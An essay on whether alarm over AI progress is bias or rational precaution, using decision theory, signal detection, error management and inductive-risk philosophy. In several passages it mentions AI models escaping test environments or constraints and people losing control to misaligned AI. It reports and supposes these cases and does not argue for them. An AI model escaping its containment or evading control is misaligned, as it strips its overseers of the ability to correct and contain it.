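# Are alarmed readings of AI advances biased, or rational precaution?

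## What is in dispute when someone is called an alarmist about AI?

An alarmed reading of an advance in artificial intelligence (AI) treats an ambiguous result as a sign of serious danger. In November 2026, well-informed people disagreed over whether to read a METR report this way. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly with the help of AI. Mother Jones reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of how AI might outrun human control, said he was "scared, sad, and angry". The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, maintained his view that AI does far worse on real work than the forecasts assume.

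Fear of machines that turn on their makers is older than the technology. In *Prospect*, the science writer Philip Ball traces it from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) to Karel Čapek's play *RUR* (1920), in which factory-made workers rebel and wipe out humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the modern version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about AI that outdoes people at nearly every task. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10 per cent.

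Critics often call such statements alarmist, which implies that the warning comes from a distorted belief about how likely harm is. But someone with a sound belief might give the same warning because they think overlooking a real danger would be far worse than worrying over nothing. An observer cannot tell from the warning alone which explanation is right.

### Four things that "alarm" runs together

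The dispute is difficult partly because "alarm" can refer to a claim about what a system can do, the probability someone gives to harm following, a recommended action, or the tone of a public statement. These often occur together, but any of them can occur without the others.

Suppose an AI company announces that a new model reached a computer outside its closed test environment. Nobody yet knows whether the model found a new way out or someone left a security gap by mistake. The security manager of a water utility suspects a gap, while her deputy is convinced that the model broke out by its own skill. She sees a 2 per cent chance that a model of this kind will disrupt the utility's pumps within the year, and he gives the same number when she presses him for one. She takes the pump controls off the internet for two weeks while her staff check them, and informs the board in two matter-of-fact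 sentences. He posts that evening that everyone is finished, but proposes no change at the utility.

The manager and the deputy hold the same credence but differ in everything else. A colleague who calls them both alarmists is faulting the manager for a decision and the deputy for a way of speaking. Evidence that the company's engineers had been careless would not rebut either complaint.

Real disputes can be separated in the same way. Naam disputes the forecasters' measurements of AI capability. From data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI, he calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an upward adjustment of his own) and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates that others extrapolate from benchmarks, the standardised tests on which developers compare models, are 33 and 41 times longer. He calls the people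 who made those estimates smart and honest, and grants that they had to work without real-world data. Someone who accepted all his figures could still think the remaining risk worth a great deal of effort to reduce.

Even a claim about capabilities may combine two claims that readers accept or reject together. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the belief that AI will soon carry out all AI research from the belief that progress will then feed on itself until superintelligence arrives, a process known as an intelligence explosion. After reading METR's findings, he moved strongly towards thinking that full automation is near, but only moderately towards expecting the explosion.

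Probability estimates cause even more confusion, because numbers that sound alike refer to different events. Hubinger's figure is for human extinction within a decade. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), hosted by the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed whether AI systems will improve themselves very rapidly on a fixed stock of computing power over about the next three years. Erdil said 10 to 20 per cent and took Kokotajlo to be above 50. Neither number is a probability of harm. Patel had opened by describing Kokotajlo as someone who believes that AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control to AI systems whose aims differ from theirs. Even in a friendly setting, Patel had dropped the condition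 and replaced the loss of control with death.

The same conversation shows that people's probability estimates only loosely determine which actions they support. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that either of their probabilities is high enough for society to need a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if safety will require a global treaty. They disagreed about pausing development, which Erdil thinks is premature.

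Tone is the least reliable guide of the four. Asked about Hubinger's estimate on the BBC programme *Newsnight*, Hinton called it "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied "Wow. Oh my god." Ball cites the exchange as an example of credulous journalism, and it may be one, but it also shows Hinton expressing a very high credence in mild words.

### Credence, cost and the point at which to act

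The manager's 2 per cent cannot be judged from one case, because she mostly expected the pumps to keep running but allowed for their stopping. An outsider can instead examine her calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Over several hundred forecasts at 2 per cent, about one in fifty should come true. If one in five does, she has been too calm, and if none does, she has probably been too worried.

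Calibration concerns only beliefs. To decide about the pumps, she also needs a loss function, which is a rule assigning a degree of harm to each kind of error. She can go wrong in two ways. If she disconnects the controls and no danger arises that would have required it, she has raised a false alarm, and her staff spend a fortnight driving out to turn valves by hand. If she leaves the controls connected and an attack comes, that is a miss, and a town loses its water. Her loss function is asymmetric because the miss is much worse. Her action threshold is the credence above which acting is better than not acting, given these harms. Here it may well be below 2 per cent, in which case she is right to disconnect the controls even though she expects the precaution to prove unnecessary.

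The threshold depends on the precaution as much as on the harm. If the only available safeguard had been to shut off the town's water for the same fortnight, the false alarm would have done nearly as much harm as the miss, and 2 per cent would have been far too low to justify the shutoff. So it makes little sense to ask whether a credence is "high enough for alarm" without naming the action. A credence that easily supports an outside audit of an AI company may not support a halt to its research.

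A false alarm does not prove that anyone made a mistake either. A well-calibrated person who takes precautions against attacks they consider 2 per cent likely will see no attack after about forty-nine in fifty of those precautions. Bystanders may also miscount false alarms, because a precaution that prevented an attack looks the same afterwards as one that was not needed.

### Inflated credences or lopsided costs

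One diagnosis is that concerned observers are biased, with higher credences in serious harm than the evidence supports. The other is that their credences are moderate and defensible, and they favour early warnings and precautions because they consider a miss far worse than a false alarm.

Ball makes a version of the bias charge, as does a Bloomberg editorial carried by The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*. Bloomberg's editors point to large surveys of the field, including the International AI Safety Report and the Stanford AI Index, which show no expert consensus behind extinction scenarios. They add that recent incidents in which AI systems escaped their constraints resulted more from poor oversight and engineering than from mysterious new powers, and that ordinary security practices can deal with such incidents.

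The point about consensus proves less than it seems to. Even if experts do not agree that extinction is likely, many may put the chance at 5 per cent, and a person who acts on that chance does not contradict the editorial. The point about the incidents is stronger. If careless containment explains an escape, the escape is weak evidence that models have acquired dangerous new abilities, though it is some evidence of how carefully companies contain them. The editors also ask Congress for mandatory confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities, clearer liability, and money for testing high-risk models. This is a fair list of precautions from people who think the worst outcomes improbable, and a reader who held the lopsided-cost view could support most of it.

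Ball's position is harder to classify. He writes that the real counter-argument is about framing and has little to do with probabilities. In his account, journalists accept insiders' estimates without asking where they come from because the industry has cultivated a myth of its own genius and the public has a century of robot stories to draw on. This explains how probability estimates could become inflated and gives a reason to discount the insiders' authority, but it does not show what the right estimate is. He also takes several AI risks seriously, including attacks on essential internet services and help with bioweapons. He objects that talk of extinction distracts from governing the technology that already exists, which is a complaint about the harm a false alarm does.

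*Red-teaming existential risk from AI* makes the most psychological version of the charge. It draws on the idea of "dysrationalia", the tendency of clever people to rely on biased intuitions and then use their cleverness to defend the result. The paper concedes that this doesn't show any particular researcher to be biased, and that arguments should be judged on their merits. The charge is also weakened by the fact that clever sceptics are as prone to dysrationalia as clever worriers.

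In *how much should the ideal person*, Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, defends people who raise concerns. She argues that warnings usually concern very bad events, so they are worth giving even when the events are improbable, and most of the events will not happen even when the person giving the warning has judged correctly. Scott Alexander makes a related case in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a doctor who advises a patient against each larger dose of an untested drug. The patient takes three doses unharmed, dismisses the doctor's warnings, and dies of the fourth. The doctor had claimed only that nobody knew the doses were safe, not that any particular one would kill.

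Neither of them thinks this excuses every alarm. Alexander restricts it to dangers that become more likely as something increases, such as a dose or the power of a technology, and he would not excuse a pundit who confidently predicts a dictatorship before every election. Grace worries that low stated probabilities could excuse any number of warnings, and wants people to collect and score the forecasts of individuals and movements. Neither dwells on another weakness in the diagnosis, that people can misjudge costs as badly as probabilities. Someone who treats an expensive precaution as nearly free will act too early even if their probability estimate is perfectly calibrated.

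Whether evidence would change an alarmed person's mind depends on why they are alarmed. If they overestimate the probability of harm, better evidence about the test or the model should reduce their alarm. If they are alarmed because the harm would be much worse than an unnecessary precaution, the same evidence may lower their estimate from 5 per cent to 3 without changing their view, because both figures are above the threshold at which they think precaution is justified. In that case, it is more useful to argue about how bad the harm would be and what the precaution gives up.

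A person can also be both biased and right to take a precaution. Suppose someone puts the probability of a harm at 30 per cent when the evidence supports 3 per cent. If a minor safeguard is justified whenever the probability exceeds 1 per cent, they are right to adopt it despite their inflated estimate. But if a more burdensome measure is justified only above 10 per cent, the same estimate leads them to adopt it wrongly. Showing that someone is biased therefore does not settle whether their precaution is sensible, nor does a sensible precaution show that their judgement is good.

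Within an alarmed group, some people may overreact while others do not. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who counts himself among the worried, thinks some of his own side have gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he gives a somewhat under 50% chance that an AI able to fully take over AI research will arrive in 2027, and he fears that some people now expect superintelligence that year. Yet he also thinks that anyone who gives it a negligible chance is plainly mistaken. Much of the sudden alarm seemed to him to come from people catching up on evidence they should have absorbed months earlier, although in *AI #194* he judged that this did not explain all of it.

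If he is right about those months, the bias ran towards calm, and calibration counts a credence that is too low as an error of the same kind as one that is too high. One possible cause comes up in *On AI Doom*, a blog essay whose author points to the simulation heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge how probable an event is from how easily they can picture it. The end of humanity at the hands of machines is hard to picture without laughing, and that difficulty is no evidence about its probability. (Ball's robot stories would push the other way, by making it easy to picture, and no one seems to have measured which effect is larger.)

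Alexander gives an example from his own past judgments that is unrelated to AI. Opponents of Joe Biden claimed in 2020 and again in 2022 that he had dementia, and each time a good public performance seemed to refute them. When the claim returned in 2024, Alexander dismissed it because of the earlier false alarms, without estimating the risk. He reckons that a man of Biden's age has about a 4 per cent chance of developing dementia in any year, or 8 per cent over the two years since Alexander had last considered the question.

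## How can lopsided costs justify alarm at a low probability?

An 8 per cent chance that a president has dementia is ample reason to give him a memory test, but perhaps not enough to replace him as a candidate. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, includes a short calculation of how probable the dementia must be to justify each action.

### The action threshold

Someone who faces a possible danger can err by acting when the danger isn't real or by holding back when it is.

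| | Danger is real | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | Hit: no mistake | False alarm: costs c |
| **Hold back** | Miss: costs m | No mistake |

Here c is the cost of the precaution, and m is the harm the precaution would have prevented minus c, because a person bears that cost even when the danger is real.

Let p be the person's credence that the danger is real. Someone who acts has a 1 − p chance of having done so for nothing, so the mistakes that come from acting cost (1 − p) × c on average. The mistakes that come from holding back cost p × m. Acting is therefore better when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to

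p > p* = c / (c + m)

where p* is the action threshold. If the two mistakes cost the same, p* is one half, and it makes sense to act only against dangers that are more likely than not. Anyone who dismisses a danger merely because it is unlikely is assuming equal costs, usually without having thought about them. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 10 per cent. At 99 times it is 1 per cent, and at 999 times 0.1 per cent. The formula has no floor, which causes trouble of its own when someone claims that everything is at stake.

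Suppose that two weeks of turning valves by hand would cost the water utility $100,000, and that a successful attack on the pumps would cost $20 million. Then m is $19.9 million and the threshold is 0.5 per cent, so the manager's credence of 2 per cent is four times as high as it needs to be. If the only precaution were to shut off the town's water for those two weeks, at a cost of $15 million, m would fall to $5 million and the threshold would rise to 75 per cent.

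### Ninety-nine false alarms for one wolf

On her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, Katja Grace applies the same reasoning to the fable of the boy who cried wolf. If losing the flock would be a hundred times worse than turning out for nothing, she writes, it is worth putting up with as many as 99 false alarms to prevent the loss. Responding to a hundred alarms, 99 of them false, costs the village as much as losing one flock, so at that rate it breaks even. In the formula, the flock is worth 100c and responding to the alarm that saves it costs c, so m is 99c and the threshold is 1 in 100.

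Ninety-nine false alarms per wolf is the limit only for the most doubtful alarms, however, and a village should do better on average. A boy who shouts whenever he puts the chance of a wolf at 1 per cent or more will sometimes shout at 5 per cent, and sometimes when he can see the wolf. If only one in a hundred of all his shouts turns out to be a wolf, he is either shouting below the threshold or overestimating the chances.

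Grace turned to the fable because several people had asked her whether those who worry about AI had cried wolf over an earlier GPT model. She knew of no one who had, but she regretted rushing to say so, because her answer seemed to concede that a single unfulfilled warning would have been shameful. By her arithmetic, it would not have been.

This arithmetic assumes that the alarm works. If the villagers drive off the wolf only half the time, each true alarm saves half a flock on average, so the threshold doubles to 1 in 50 and the tolerable number of false alarms for each true one falls to 49. It also assumes that every alarm does the same harm. The first broken night of a summer is a nuisance, but the thirtieth may lose the village part of its harvest, and an alarm that does five times as much harm is justified only if the probability of a wolf is at least 5 per cent. Finally, it assumes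 that the villagers keep coming when they are called, since an unanswered alarm saves no sheep.

The example also treats the village as one person. If most of the sheep belong to the shepherd while her neighbours lose sleep, their thresholds will differ. A neighbour whose own loss would be only ten times as bad as turning out has a threshold of 1 in 10, so he would rather stay in bed for most of the alarms that she is right, by her own reckoning, to raise. Calls to slow down AI research have the same structure, since the people who would lose income or useful products are often not the people who worry most about catastrophe. Two groups may accept the same probability and the same formula and still disagree because each counts its own losses.

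### How strong the evidence must be

A person rarely starts from a finished credence. They begin with some estimate of how likely the danger is, which statisticians call a prior and write as π, and revise it when evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence bears on the question: it is how much more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. Multiplying the prior odds, π / (1 − π), by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the evidence. Since acting makes sense when those odds exceed c / m, the rule becomes: warn when

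likelihood ratio > [(1 − π) / π] × [c / m]

The first bracket grows as the danger becomes rarer, and the second shrinks as a miss becomes relatively more costly. The table gives the likelihood ratio a warning requires, first with equal costs and then with the shepherd's costs.

| Prior (π) | Miss and false alarm equally costly | Miss 99 times as costly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 99 | 1 |
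| 0.1% | 999 | about 10 |

With a prior of 1 per cent and the shepherd's costs, the required ratio is exactly 1, so any evidence that favours a wolf at all should make her shout. With a prior of 0.1 per cent, she needs evidence ten times as probable with a wolf nearby as without one. A rustle in the hedge is not enough, because the wind causes one on most nights. With a prior of 10 per cent, she should shout unless she has strong evidence that no wolf is there. So two people with the same costs can respond differently to the same ambiguous sign and both be right, given their priors.

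The quality of the evidence matters as much as the costs. Suppose losing a flock is as bad as 100 alarms. Wolves come on one night in a thousand, and the shepherd's dog barks on half of those nights and on 4 per cent of the others. A bark then has a likelihood ratio of 12.5, just enough to justify calling the village. Over 10,000 nights the dog will bark at five of the ten wolves and about 400 times at nothing. Calling the village at each bark means 405 alarms and five lost flocks, equivalent to about 905 alarms. Never calling loses ten flocks, equivalent to 1,000 alarms, and calling every night means 10,000 alarms. But if the dog barked on 6 per cent of the nights without wolves, and the stakes stayed the same, calling at each bark would be equivalent to about 1,100 alarms, which is worse than never calling.

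Engineers developed this way of thinking, called signal detection theory, for electronic signals in the 1950s, and psychologists then adopted it. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate it with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually comes with high pressure in the eye. In their simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Any cut-off the doctor chooses will misclassify some patients, and lowering it to catch more diseased eyes also flags more healthy ones.

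Their example from breast cancer screening illustrates the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. A radiologist who calls women back when the probability of cancer reaches 5 per cent might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly call back 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2 per cent would find 95 cancers and wrongly call back 50 healthy women. The extra false alarms would far outnumber the extra cancers found, because healthy women greatly outnumber women with cancer. In a group of 2,000 women, 100 of whom had the disease, the lower threshold would find 15 more cancers and wrongly call back 570 more healthy women, or 38 for each extra cancer. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to frighten a healthy woman and test her again.

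The radiologist in this example reads the images equally well under both policies. Swets and colleagues insist on measuring accuracy, the ability to tell sick from healthy, separately from the choice of threshold. The number of false alarms depends on both. Someone who finds 95 cancers and wrongly calls back 50 healthy women may just be cautious. But someone who finds 80 and wrongly calls back 50 is a worse reader than a colleague who finds the same 80 and wrongly calls back 20. A critic who lists an observer's false alarms about AI, without asking how many real problems the observer caught, cannot tell whether the observer is cautious or inaccurate.

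Doctors can also order a test before deciding whether to treat a patient. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, derives two thresholds for the probability of disease, one at which ordering a test becomes worthwhile and a higher one at which treating without testing is better. In AI, the equivalent of the test is an outside audit.

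### False alarms that evolution favoured

The same calculation may explain why bodies produce so many false alarms. Fever, cough, pain and anxiety are protective responses, and they often appear when nothing threatens the body. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, compares them to a smoke detector that goes off when someone burns toast, which people accept because they want it to go off in every real fire. In his example, a person hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, natural selection should favour running whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 100. As in the shepherd's case, the threshold is the loss from responding divided by the full loss from the harm.

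Nesse concludes that 99 per cent of such responses will be false alarms and still normal. That figure holds only for noises exactly at the threshold, since a louder or closer noise is more likely to be a lion. He adds that doctors can often suppress a cough or a fever without harm, because the body's defences respond more strongly than most situations require. But suppression is occasionally disastrous, as when a patient whose cough has been blocked after surgery develops pneumonia, so a long run of needless coughs does not make coughing useless.

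However, the principle explains why a creature has a low threshold for alarm without showing that the threshold suits its present surroundings. A panic attack in a supermarket is a normal product of a system whose benefits once outweighed its harms, but it does not protect the shopper from any danger.

The psychologists Haselton and Buss (2000) made a bolder claim about beliefs in *Error Management Theory*. They proposed that when one kind of mistake regularly did our ancestors more harm than the other, people evolved to lean towards the less harmful mistake, even if they made more mistakes overall. They tested the idea on courtship. For an ancestral man, they reasoned, missing a willing partner was worse than having an advance rejected, so they predicted that men would overestimate women's sexual interest. An ancestral woman who overestimated a man's commitment risked raising a child alone,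 so they predicted that women would underestimate it.

Haselton and Buss gave questionnaires to 217 students and then to another 289. In part of the second study, students rated how far various behaviours signalled sexual interest, on a scale from −3 to +3. Men's ratings of women averaged 0.12, women's ratings of other women −0.34, and women's ratings of themselves −1.69. Women rated men's willingness to commit lower than men rated other men's or their own. When men answered similar questions about their own sisters, their overestimate of sexual interest largely disappeared, as the theory had predicted, since a brother gains nothing by it. Nobody can measure real intentions directly, so Haselton and Buss had to treat people's ratings of themselves and of their own sex as the standard of truth, though they granted that both may be distorted.

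Other researchers have questioned the explanation. Samara, Roth and Kret (2021), in *The Role of Emotion Projection, Sexual Desire, and Self-Rated Attractiveness*, describe a revived debate over whether men who overestimate a woman's interest are projecting their own interest onto her. If they are, the pattern might have little to do with the cost of a missed chance. *The subtleties of error management*, a paper in *Evolution and Human Behavior*, makes a more basic objection, that error management theory is unclear about what "bias" means. If it means that people act as if a danger or an opportunity were likely, the theory adds nothing to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice from which the threshold formula comes. If it means that people hold false but useful beliefs, the claim is new, but it requires an explanation of why evolution did not give people accurate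 beliefs and a low threshold instead.

Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, tried to separate the two in a laboratory. They had 670 people at the University of Zurich guess a hidden state for money. A die roll made the state red with probability one third and blue with probability two thirds, and each guesser received a private hint that was right 60 per cent of the time. In one version, the two wrong guesses cost the same. In the other, guessing blue when the state was red cost 12 Swiss francs, and the opposite error cost 6. For some players, the experimenters described the red state in words suggesting that someone was handing out rewards and punishments, hoping to trigger an evolved tendency to see hidden agents behind events.

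Players guessed red 16.9 per cent of the time when the two errors cost the same and 58.8 per cent when missing red cost twice as much. The wording had no detectable effect. The threshold formula predicts much of this. With equal costs, a player should guess red only if its probability is above 50 per cent, and even a red hint raises it only to about 43 per cent. Doubling the cost of missing red lowers the threshold to one third, so a red hint is enough. A player who relied on the hint alone and calculated perfectly would never have guessed red in the first version and would have guessed it a little under half the time in the second. Real players guessed red more often than that in both versions, though some of them could also see what others had guessed.

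Efferson and colleagues acknowledge that players may have such a bias and that a few words on a screen failed to trigger it. The experiment does show that a twofold difference in costs can more than triple the rate at which people choose an unlikely option, even when they know the true odds from the start. The researchers make the same point about courtship, using the example of a man who approaches every woman in a bar and goes home alone. He may overestimate his chances, or he may know exactly how poor they are and not mind rejection much.

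Supporters of error management also use it to explain unrealistic optimism, the opposite of alarm. They argue that overconfidence is useful when success would bring large gains and failure would do little harm. Anneli Jefferson argues that this explanation fits the data badly and that some evidence contradicts it. Because the theory can explain either needless fear or needless hope by changing its assumptions about the gains and losses our ancestors faced, it needs independent evidence of what those were.

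### Forecasts that lean one way

Economists have studied this question with much better data, since they can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened. In 1969 Clive Granger showed that a forecaster whose errors do more harm in one direction should deliberately shift the forecast in the other. For example, if arriving at an airport a minute late is nine times as bad as arriving a minute early, a traveller should allow enough time for the drive to leave a 1 in 10 chance of being late, as the threshold formula also implies. Someone who mistook that allowance for a prediction of the average journey would see the traveller arrive early nine times in ten and conclude that they were very bad at estimating traffic. Peter Christoffersen and Francis Diebold extended the analysis in 1997, showing among other things that the margin should change as uncertainty changes. A careful traveller leaves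 earlier on days when journey times vary more, even if the average journey is no longer.

This makes it hard to test whether forecasters are rational. The usual test assumes that errors in both directions are equally bad, so a rational forecaster's errors should average zero and be unpredictable from anything the forecaster knew at the time. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) examined how much depends on that assumption in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*. They studied 108 people in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey, who had forecast the growth of national output (before adjusting for inflation) in at least 20 quarters. Ninety of them had predicted too little growth on average. Twenty-nine failed a standard test that about five of 108 rational forecasters would fail by chance.

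They then dropped the assumption that forecasters treat both kinds of error as equally bad, and used a number between 0 and 1, called alpha, to set how heavily a forecaster weighs each kind. At one half the weights are equal, and below it, predicting too much growth is worse than predicting too little. For each forecaster they estimated the alpha that would make the forecasts look rational, then checked whether the same value worked for several kinds of information at once, such as the forecaster's last error and the last growth figure. They needed this check because some value of alpha can always explain a single average skew, whereas a forecaster who ignored useful information would tend to need different values to explain different patterns of errors.

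With equal costs, between 19 and 56 of the 108 forecasters failed, depending on which information the test took into account. When alpha could vary, nobody failed in four of the seven versions of the test, and in most of the others about as many failed as chance would produce. The explanation did not need extreme preferences. Most estimates of alpha lay between 0.3 and 0.5, and a forecaster at 0.4 treats predicting too much growth as one and a half times as bad as predicting too little.

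This does not prove that the forecasters were rational. Elliott and colleagues warn that with so few forecasts from each person, their test could easily miss real mistakes. The costs are also inferred from the forecasts, since the survey did not measure what an error would cost. Those costs may be private. An analyst whose fees depend on impressing clients may have good personal reasons to skew forecasts in a way that misleads everyone else. So may a commentator on AI who gains attention from frightening predictions, or a company executive who gains investors from reassuring ones.

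The finding means that forecasts or warnings that lean in one direction do not by themselves show that the people who made them were irrational, because a person with sound beliefs and lopsided costs would produce the same pattern. But this defence is too easy if people can choose the costs afterwards. A commentator who has raised 500 false alarms for every real danger can say that a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm. After 5,000, they can say it is 5,000 times as bad, so no record of false alarms could count against them.

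Later work on economic forecasts gives some reason to be suspicious of this method. In *Asymmetric loss in the Greenbook and the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Wang and Lee (2014) applied it to successive periods, using the survey and the forecasts that the Federal Reserve's staff prepare for its policymakers. The lopsidedness they estimated changed over time in both size and direction. The true costs may have changed with economic conditions, or the method may have mistaken ordinary errors for lopsided costs, and the forecasts alone are not enough to tell which.

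Elliott and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to collect data on what errors actually cost forecasters. They made a small start with another survey, which records where its forecasters work. They reasoned that academics have less reason to skew a forecast than economists in industry, whose employers lose money on unsold stock when growth disappoints. None of the six academics failed the test that assumed equal costs, compared with one of twelve industry forecasters and six of fifteen in banking. The groups are tiny, and academics and industry forecasters had nearly the same result. But the argument about academics is based on what is known of their work rather than on their forecasts, so the forecasts could have contradicted it.

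## Should the cost of being wrong change what one believes or says?

If a company would lose money on unsold stock, its economist may help it by forecasting less growth than they expect. But a hospital that reads the same forecast faces different risks and cannot tell how much the economist lowered it out of caution. A warning about AI can mislead people in the same way. Philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether the consequences of an error may influence a scientific claim itself, or only the decisions people base on it.

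### How sure is sure enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison, but can be much less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the builders of the first atomic bomb had wanted to be that the explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in that form.

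The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Rudner's argument implies that an AI company should accept the sentence "this model shows dangerous capability" on weaker evidence than it would want for a claim about the model's prose style, because wrongly accepting the sentence holds back a useful product, while wrongly rejecting it may give criminals a weapon.

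In policy, the same issue appears as a dispute over the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide positive evidence that it is safe, as other high-risk industries do. If a test result is ambiguous, the first rule would allow the model and the second would not.

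### The child and the monkey

Rudner's examples work because everyone knows what drugs and belt buckles are for. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, imagined a batch of polio vaccine from which a tested sample contained no live virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but too weak for the child, so no single decision to accept or reject the batch suits both. If the most cautious user set the standard, the vet would throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkey. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should tell both how probable it is that the batch is safe and let each decide.

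Many people might likewise act on the statement that a model shows dangerous capability, such as a developer who is thinking of blocking questions about viruses, a hospital that uses the model to summarise patients' notes, and a legislator drafting a ban. On Jeffrey's view, the testers should give all of them only a probability, such as "we see a 3 per cent chance that this model could enable an untrained person to make a dangerous pathogen".

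Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that anyone who reports a probability of 3 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3 per cent, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of that kind either. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties, including that physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability. But he thought that even if these difficulties refuted his own view, they could not save Rudner's.

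Jeffrey seems right about belief. The manager of the water utility can be 2 per cent confident that an attack is coming without having decided to be certain of that figure. Public statements are harder to defend this way, because someone has to choose the words. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they must report their results. An adviser who may only call a risk "low", "moderate" or "high" has to choose a label for one on the border, and rounding it up harms different people from rounding it down. Letting the adviser give a number or a range would remove much of this problem.

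### Seven pathologists and one set of slides

Judgements about how bad an error would be can also affect a number without its readers knowing. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, traces several such judgements through research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of tumours in rats that had been given dioxin for two years. Pathologists have examined the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The third time, in 1990, seven pathologists examined them at the request of the paper industry. They had a new classification system meant to make such judgements clearer, but they still disagreed and settled the doubtful cases by majority vote.

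Dioxin will look safer than it may be if a pathologist calls every borderline growth harmless, and more dangerous if the pathologist calls them all cancerous. Regulators rely heavily on this study of rats given dioxin, and the state of Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 count. Hiding the rats' doses from the pathologists would normally guard against bias in either direction, but at the higher doses the slides also showed other liver damage, so the pathologists could tell which rats had received dioxin.

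Douglas finds similar choices before and after the counting. Researchers must decide how large a difference between dosed and undosed rats counts as a real effect, and whether dioxin has a safe dose. The study had 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect one extra cancer per hundred rats, so seeing no effect at the lowest dose does not show that dose is safe. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about a hundred times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

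Tests of AI models involve comparable choices. Testers can't ethically watch an amateur try to build a bioweapon with a model's help, so they use substitutes, such as whether the model helps people pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains. Developers then choose how far short of the feared ability the model should be when they are warned, and set a pass mark that should warn them at that point.

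Suppose graders read 200 of a model's answers and find 20 that clearly give dangerous help and 30 that arguably do. If they count the doubtful answers as harmless, the rate is 10 per cent, and if they count them as dangerous, it is 25 per cent. If the company defines dangerous capability as a rate of 20 per cent or more, whether the model meets that definition depends on how the graders count the doubtful answers.

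This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks reporting a probability keeps values out of science. But it does not defeat Jeffrey's advice, because the graders can report 20 clear cases and 30 doubtful ones and let readers decide how to treat the doubtful ones. They cannot leave every judgement to readers, since a test involves hundreds of small choices about tasks and wording. For the rest, Rudner sensibly proposes that scientists be as precise as they can about the value judgements they have made.

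Douglas also limits the role of values. They can help decide how much evidence is enough, but wanting a claim to be true is no reason to believe it. *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science* challenges her later account of this limit but quotes her reason for it, that "wishing does not make it so". The same applies to fear. If a disaster would be twice as bad as people had thought, there is more reason to guard against it, but it is no more likely to happen.

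### Believing and treating as

Jeffrey illustrates the difference between belief and action with a frozen lake. Someone may be 80 per cent confident that the ice will hold, but must still either skate or stay on the bank. An onlooker who sees only the skating may suppose that the skater is certain, just as someone who watches the manager disconnect the pumps may suppose that she expects an attack.

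She is treating the new model as dangerous without believing that it will attack, much as AI developers apply safeguards to a model before they have established its abilities. If she believed that an attack was coming, she would call the police and tell the town to store water. Because she thinks it improbable, she takes only the precautions that are worth taking at a 2 per cent chance. Similarly, a hospital isolates a patient who might have an infectious disease but doesn't start a harsh treatment until a test confirms the disease.

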